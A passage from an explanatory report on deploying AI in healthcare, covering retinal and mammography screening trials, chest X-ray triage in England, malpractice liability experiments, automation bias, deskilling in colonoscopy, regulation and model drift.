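| Need treatment, and get an appointment that month | about 22 | 46 | 36 |

Referring everyone gets the fewest patients treated that month here, because people with healthy eyes take more than half of the appointments. If the hospital had 300 appointments, the same rule would reach all 46 patients, but it would also send 152 more people to the hospital than the remote check would. Sending people home would miss ten patients however many appointments the hospital had. Older people would probably lose most from that rule, because cataracts and small pupils make the retina harder to photograph.

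Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the company changed its procedure so that eye specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This gave some of the reading back to the specialists whose time the software was meant to save.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger, later study of 7,651 patients screened in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease and detected 91% of cases, compared with 85% for retinal specialists. The specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study could not show how much work the software would save them.

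Clinics in that study referred 31.5% of the patients, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million patients and referred the same share, hospitals would receive about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for every retinal specialist. Other eye doctors could see many of these patients, but faster grading at the clinic would still help only those who could then get an appointment.

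### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

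*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. For every 100 women, 90 would have one reading and ten would have two, making 110 readings instead of the 200 needed to read every mammogram twice. This rule alone would cut readings by 45%, close to the 44.2% reported in the trial.

The radiologists found more cancers with less reading. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with no significant increase in false positives. The trial can't show how much of the increase in detection came from the marks on the images and how much came from choosing which mammograms got a second reader.

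The saving in reading time comes with slightly more follow-up work. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the trial's interim analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with the software and 2.0% without it. For every 100,000 women screened, using the software would mean about 88,000 fewer readings and 200 more women to examine. A programme short of radiologists would probably accept this, provided its assessment clinics have room.

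Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily make women better off, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, are a more telling measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no worse with the software, and it did. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an effect of the software.

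With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates correspond to roughly 74 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Without the software, radiologists might have found many of the other 63 at the next screening round, and some might never have become dangerous. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes a more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next round would help settle this, because if the software merely brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the women screened with it.

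The trial's gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, doesn't settle the question either. The calculation includes every cancer found at screening, so finding 74 more harmless tumours would raise sensitivity as much as finding 74 more dangerous ones. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the gain was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram.

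Other programmes have used similar software in different ways. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The study also tried AI as a third reader. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a meeting where radiologists decide whom to recall, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but both radiologists still had to read every mammogram and the meeting had more cases to discuss. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect across the trials but advises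 readers not to use it, because the trials addressed different questions.

### When the radiologist and the software disagree

In MASAI, radiologists still had to decide what to do about the software's marks. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital made such decisions. One department looked for breast cancer, another looked for lung cancer, and the third estimated bone age from X-rays to see whether children were growing normally.

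In all three departments, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those in the lung cancer department consistently used the results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to what they already knew. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not make the AI results part of their reasoning.

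The study covers one hospital, and the departments differed in their tools, images and time pressure as well as their habits. It can't show that the lung cancer department's patients did better, but it does show why the same kind of tool may change care in one department and hardly affect it in another. Questioning a result also takes time, and a department that bought the software to read faster may be reluctant to allow that time.

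An experiment suggests that radiologists find it hard to combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement, even when they try. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing professional radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. Both are based on the same image, so a shadow that misleads the radiologist may also mislead the software, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

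*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the software was right, or become used to agreeing with it. Mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

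The number of scans rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. So roughly 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading these scans in a typical month.

A large English trial shows how much work disagreements between AI software and radiology reports can create. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and found that they disagreed on 28,261, or 30%. Senior radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's summary gives 6,750, but that number seems to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) More than half of the 4,994 were minor findings for the family doctor to follow up, and 672 were suspected lung cancers.

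If reporters dismiss the software's flags, some patients may wait longer for a diagnosis. Among people who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software had marked as abnormal and the report had called normal. They waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had called the X-ray abnormal. This doesn't prove that the reporters made 53 mistakes, because the software might have flagged an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. A tumour that is hard to see is also likely to take longer to diagnose in any case.

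Staff at the same five hospitals said in interviews that the software flagged too much (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*). Radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected a false alarm, because they were responsible for the report. Each such decision can send a healthy person for a CT scan and delay someone else who needed the slot.

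### Buying and installing chest software in England

In 2023, NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of the networks in 2024, using interviews, meetings and documents, and reported the results in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*.

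The programme expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and begin using the software a month later. In the three networks the researchers followed most closely, contracts were ready four to ten months late. The software was in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

Each network had to find specialists in radiology, IT and purchasing to assess four to nine bids. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. The suppliers had also done little to adapt their bids to the hospitals' computer systems. The networks chose two of the 16 suppliers that bid, and some of the unsuccessful bidders complained of bias or took legal action. The networks could not sign contracts for the trusts, so in some networks each trust had to complete its own.

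Each trust then had to repeat much of the installation work. The software had to exchange data with the systems that store scans and manage the reporting queue, and these differed between trusts. The safety and data-protection forms differed too, and many trusts could not or would not accept another trust's version. One network avoided part of this work because its trusts already shared systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common system, which delayed this tool but should make the next one easier to install.

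The programme was meant to relieve overstretched departments, but setting it up took staff time from them. Where there was a project manager, that person arranged meetings and chased approvals. Elsewhere, radiologists, radiographers and IT staff did this work on top of their normal jobs. In an interview about the later phase of the research, Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), one of the researchers said that some trusts took staff away from their regular duties altogether, and that those staff's inexperience in managing such projects sometimes delayed the launch.

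Most networks trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, report that some staff still lacked confidence afterwards and would have liked practice cases. At one hospital, staff did not need a personal account to use the imaging system, so the hospital could not limit the software to trained staff. It kept a training log instead, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

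Staff were trained to read each scan before looking at the AI report, so that the software would not influence their first impression. Sorting the queue partly defeats this purpose, because a radiologist who opens a scan from the "critical" list already knows the software has flagged it.

### Faster reports and the same wait

Eight of the ten networks planned to use the software to sort the queue. Woznitza and colleagues tested this function alone at five trusts, randomly choosing the days on which the software moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate review. The person writing the report could see the software's findings every day, so the trial did not measure whether AI helps people read X-rays.

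The median time to a report was 34 hours on days with sorting and 47 hours on days without. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Lung cancer patients got their diagnosis after 44 days with sorting and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatment did not start sooner, and the cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis.

In a statement from University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026), the trial's lead researcher, Nick Woznitza, blamed the steps after the report, including the CT appointment, the clinic visit and the meeting of specialists. His explanation is consistent with the figures, since thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. Even if none of that saving had been lost in later steps, patients would have been diagnosed only half a day earlier. The trial was designed to detect a reduction of ten days.

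A faster report could save much more time if it arrived before the patient went home. Woznitza and colleagues point to their earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), in which radiographers working without AI reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the trial included only 49 people with cancer. In the AI trial, only 172 people had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray, 88 with AI sorting and 84 without.

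A radiologist told Stavropoulou and colleagues that his department could provide same-day CT scans only by delaying other patients: "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?" At another of the five hospitals, patients with abnormal X-rays could already get a CT scan the same day, and the staff expected little benefit from the software. Sorting the queue is therefore most likely to help where X-ray reports take a long time but CT scans are readily available.

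The later results from the national programme loosely fit this explanation. The researchers told Nuffield Trust that outcomes were better at trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity. But results varied between trusts in ways they could not explain, and follow-up increased at some and decreased at others. They judged the software cost-effective because total costs fell slightly, although the gain in patients' health was negligible. The savings are uncertain because trusts reported their implementation costs afterwards and incompletely.

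The UK government nevertheless plans to extend the software to every English trust by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* states that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". An average for all scans should be lower than a figure for the most complex ones, with or without AI. The comparison also covers only the time to report. The trial found an improvement in that time but not in the time to diagnosis.

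Trusts can also change the software's threshold for an abnormal finding, and Ramsay and colleagues expect them to do so during the first months to control demand for further scans. Two people with the same X-ray may then get different care because one hospital has more CT scanners. Patients are unlikely to know this, since two of the ten networks had no plans to tell them that AI was involved.

### Which patients the studies compare

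None of the 114 studies of AI in radiology that Ramsay and colleagues reviewed measured AI's effect on inequalities. The English networks had to consider equality when they chose a supplier, but this rarely affected the decision, and some of those involved called it box-ticking.

The networks' own rules may matter more. One used the software only for patients over 40, while others included everyone. Some limited it to patients referred by a family doctor or outpatient clinic, so an X-ray taken in an emergency department would not move up the queue. Such limits may be reasonable, for example because younger people have a lower risk of cancer, but a hospital that measures only the patients who qualify won't notice if the rest wait longer.

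Woznitza and colleagues found no benefit from sorting at any of the five trusts, which served quite different populations. MASAI's consistent results across age groups and breast density are more encouraging, but they cover only women who came for screening. Lung cancer patients and carers who spoke to Stavropoulou and colleagues described delays that began before any X-ray, when a family doctor dismissed their symptoms. One man said patients would "never get the benefit of the AI unless the doctor actually sends you".

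## Who decides and who is answerable when AI advises

A clinician who receives AI advice needs the authority to accept or reject it and the ability to check whether it is right. If the patient is harmed, someone is liable, meaning they must answer for it, in court if necessary. A senior doctor treating her own patient without AI usually has the authority, the ability to check and the liability, but with AI tools a person can have some of these without the others. The nurses who photographed eyes in Thailand could often read a picture that the software had rejected, but the study's rules required them to refer the patient anyway. Duke's emergency physicians could decide on treatment, but they couldn't check a Sepsis Watch score because it came without reasons, and some feared being sued over it. The managers who choose an alert threshold help decide how many sick patients the software will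 miss, and most patients will never learn who they are.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people can protect machines in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, while the technology's reputation stays intact.

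One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which began when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor and had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

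Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction.

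The closest well-known hospital case involves a computerised medicine cabinet, not AI. In 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted a former nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center of criminally negligent homicide. She had used the cabinet's override function and taken out a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Her defenders argued that nurses at the hospital used the override routinely, and prosecutors did not charge the hospital. The case partly fits Elish's idea, but the vial carried a warning that the nurse could have read, so she had much more control than the Therac-25 technicians.

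For clinical AI, the moral crumple zone is still mostly a prediction. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The physicians at Duke and the radiographers who used chest X-ray software in England feared blame for decisions about AI output, which is different from being blamed. But fear alone can change care, as it did when radiographers accepted the software's flags despite doubting them.

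### Mock juries and the missed brain bleed

Because real verdicts are scarce, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One didn't mention AI, and in the others AI either found the problem or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

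Several of the same researchers later used the brain bleed case again in an experiment with 282 participants. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes two versions of the case, and AI correctly flagged the scan in both. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

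| What the mock jurors read about the brain bleed | Share who judged against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | just over 56% |
| 2025: AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025: AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate | about 33% |
| 2025: AI found it | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

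The radiologist misses the same bleed in every version of the experiment. It may still be fair to judge a radiologist more harshly for ignoring a warning, since the warning was a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often such warnings are right. The Epic sepsis model in Houston produced about twelve false alarms for every correct one, and a doctor who dismisses such an alert is not being careless. A jury needs the tool's error rates to judge whether ignoring a warning was careless, and the experiment suggests that jurors do take them into account.

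These results don't fit the moral crumple zone well. Elish's operators took the blame when a machine failed, but the mock jurors were harshest on the radiologist when the AI was right. When the AI also missed the bleed, they were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, although the six-point difference could be chance. The jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiments can't show whether they would have preferred to blame the hospital or the software company.

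Reading the scan twice lowered the share of adverse judgements by about 22 percentage points. If about 140 people read each version of the story, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 points. The extra reading did not help the patient in the story, but in practice a first look without AI might catch some bleeds. If it takes two minutes, it adds 333 hours of work per 10,000 scans. The hospital decides whether to pay for those hours, but the radiologist faces the jury. English trusts already train staff to read each scan before opening the AI report, which might also protect them legally.

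Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that the threat of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients would then have more unnecessary scans and the anxiety they cause.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would avoid unusual treatment advice from AI because malpractice law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how US adults judge such decisions. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The software recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician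 could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas US malpractice cases often go before a jury.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the software recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
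|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

Doctors who gave the standard dose got lower ratings if the software had recommended an unusual one. Among US adults, this difference fell by about two-thirds, from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 in 2023. People may have become more used to AI being wrong, or the two groups of online participants may have differed in other ways. Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a successful replication, and they did replicate the order of the ratings, but not the size of the difference. Among German physicians, the difference was 0.24 points and not statistically significant.

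A doctor who follows unusual AI advice therefore seems to face no more legal risk than one who rejects it, contrary to the scholars' prediction. Doctors who reject standard advice face the most risk, but they are also departing from normal practice, so rejecting the software's advice is only part of the reason.

None of these experiments included opposing lawyers or a jury's deliberations. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues argue that the findings matter anyway, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

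### Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes

Holding a clinician responsible for AI advice makes most sense if she can tell when the advice is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it, makes wrong advice harder to recognise.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 (30%) were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them. A real product with a 30% error rate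 would also probably not stay in use for long.

Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model. One group got error-free advice, and the other got advice with deliberate mistakes in three cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and the other group scored 14 points lower. If accuracy was the same on the three cases without mistakes, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. AI-Rx attributes the lower score to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. The trial shows that even trained doctors did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice, but it can't show whether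 they would have done better without AI.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The software suggested diagnoses every time, but the doctors saw them in only some consultations. When the software was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of cases if they had seen the suggestion and 38.8% if they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors therefore often make the same mistake as the software without prompting, so a study that counts every shared mistake as automation bias will exaggerate the problem.

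The doctors still did better overall with the software. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But one of the three researchers works for the company that makes it, and doctors without the software could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Deskilling is a slower problem, in which clinicians who rely on a tool become less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

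*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

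Other changes might explain the study's result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

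The results with the software switched on also raise doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be chance. In earlier trials, the software raised detection by about eight percentage points. Deskilling could explain the Polish figures if the software made up for only part of the lost skill, but a change in patients or a heavier workload could also explain them.

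The study drew several replies. In a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who no longer have to watch every frame may use their attention better elsewhere. They accept that this becomes unsafe if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the software fails, and suggest that hospitals schedule practice with the AI off and audit performance with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant only to generate a hypothesis.

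A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and in 27.2% after losing it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but kept no clear benefit afterwards. Some of them performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so their result is less certain. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies.

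The two studies may not conflict, because they counted different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so any skill they lost may have been in finding small growths that the Norwegian trial did not count.

A three-year Japanese study also found no deskilling, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study came from a single centre and involved developers of the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without the software as with it. The letter suggests that marks on trivial growths distract doctors from dangerous ones. But the study did not assign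 patients at random, so those with more worrying symptoms may have been examined without AI more often.

The evidence for automation bias is stronger than the evidence for deskilling. Even a doctor who has kept her skills can fail to use them when the screen shows a confidently worded suggestion.

### What the rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records, and must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

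In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says clinicians should be able to find out which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how its developers tested it and, in plain language, how it works. They should also learn if important data about their patient are missing. The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician may have no time to review this information. Since the revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules on software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

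The legal test is whether a clinician can review the advice, regardless of whether clinicians do so or catch the mistakes when they try. The doctors in the language model trial were free to consult other sources, and many still accepted wrong advice. Sepsis Watch was exempt in 2018 even though it gave no reasons for its scores. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a medical device.

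The EU's AI Act puts more duties on the hospital itself, as a "deployer" of AI. For high-risk systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices, the hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use and inform the maker if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell staff about a high-risk system before using it in their workplace. At least on paper, the people who check the system must therefore also have the authority to act, so a nurse who may only record that she saw an alert would not count as oversight.

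The EU AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 August 2028. The duties for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed taking medical devices out of the direct scope of most of these rules.

Texas and California have passed laws that keep a person in charge when AI is used. Since September 2025, Texas has let clinicians use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients about it. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, and a licensed professional has to make that decision. Neither law gives hospital staff a general right to override AI without being disciplined. Nurses who want that protection may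 have to get it from their employer or through a union contract, as some at HCA have tried to do.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI that prescribes medication without a clinician approving each decision. Since 2024, the state has been able to relax its rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with its AI office. It already lets one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit.

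*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm it can do.

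The stages are good at catching common mistakes but can miss rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 200, and the physician recognises every mistake. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, and an 8% chance that the first 500 include none. A mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably not appear among the first 500. The weekly sample could find it later, but only if it includes enough patients. The physician may also get used to approving prescriptions and miss mistakes, as the automation bias experiments suggest.

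The physician can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, but in the second the patient may already be using the cream. In the third, most patients get a prescription that no doctor has seen. This is a reasonable way to test AI prescribing of acne creams. With blood thinners, a mistake could kill someone before a physician finds it a week later, so a state would need many more patients in the first stage or a different plan.

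### Who should be liable

The main argument for making hospitals and developers liable is that they control how the tool is built and used. Developers choose the training data and test the model, and hospitals choose the product, the alert threshold and the number of staff who respond. A radiologist with two minutes per scan can't change any of this, and experiments suggest that she will miss some of the software's mistakes however conscientious she is. If she alone is liable, the hospital can save money by cutting her reading time without paying for the mistakes that follow. She can protect herself by ordering more scans, which has little downside for her but may harm patients.

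Another argument for leaving liability with clinicians is their control over care. A doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and notice what the record leaves out. If she were never liable for following AI, she would have less reason to make these checks. Patients also benefit from having one clear person to sue. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can be held to account. If liability were shared, an injured patient might have to work out whether a wrong score came from the model, the hospital's data feed or a threshold that somebody changed last year. If developers were liable, they might charge more to cover the risk or stop selling to small hospitals.

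Radiologists are divided over legal responsibility for harm caused by AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The case for holding clinicians liable is strongest when a competent person with enough time would have spotted the mistake. It is weak when the software gave no reasons, the hospital allowed no time to check or the clinician had no authority to refuse. Hospitals should be liable in those cases, since they can fix the problem, and developers should be liable for defects that a hospital couldn't have found. Many hospitals already pay compensation for the negligence of clinicians they employ. But if the law first requires a finding that the clinician was at fault, her career can still suffer for a decision somebody else made.

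Under a revised EU directive, software counts as a product, so a patient harmed by defective AI can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Patients still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume this in some technically complex cases.

All of these arrangements require a record of what the software showed, when it showed it and who saw it. Otherwise a court can't tell a doctor who ignored a correct warning from one who never received it. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for this purpose because patients often have years to bring a claim.

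## Keeping a deployed tool working: monitoring, retuning and withdrawal

A hospital that records what its software showed can also use those records to check whether the tool still works. A model is trained on data from past patients, so later changes in patients, treatment or data can alter its performance. Researchers call this drift. When it happens, the software keeps producing alerts and shows no error message, but more of the alerts may be wrong.

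### What changes after launch

A model can drift, or become less accurate, when clinicians' habits change. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that learns from lactate tests. Doctors tend to order the test when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to treat an order as a warning sign. If the hospital then tells staff to test more patients, an order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis and the model becomes less accurate. Launching a tool can itself cause drift. Sepsis Watch also uses lactate tests as an input, and a campaign to complete the sepsis bundle is likely to increase testing.

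The data can change too. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, models trained on diagnosis codes got worse from 2020 because hospitals began using new codes during the pandemic. A new laboratory analyser that reads slightly higher than the old one can push patients over an alert threshold even though they are no sicker. A vendor can also release a new version of a model, as Epic has done with its sepsis model. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of which version is running, name one person accountable for the tool and reassess it after an update.

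A model's performance can decline only modestly even after many years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010.

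Some models hardly drift, so a hospital can't assume that its model has got worse because it is old. From 2013 to 2023, Scotland's health service used the same version of a model that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* tested its successor, trained on data up to May 2014, at several dates up to May 2017 and found no significant loss of performance. Predicting admissions over a whole year may depend less on current testing habits than predicting sepsis within hours does.

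### Duke's deterioration alerts

Duke's alerts for adult patients who are getting worse needed adjusting even though the model had performed well in testing, according to an April 2026 account by DIHI, the innovation group that built Sepsis Watch. Duke tested the machine learning model throughout 2024 and began using it at Duke University Hospital on 28 May 2025.

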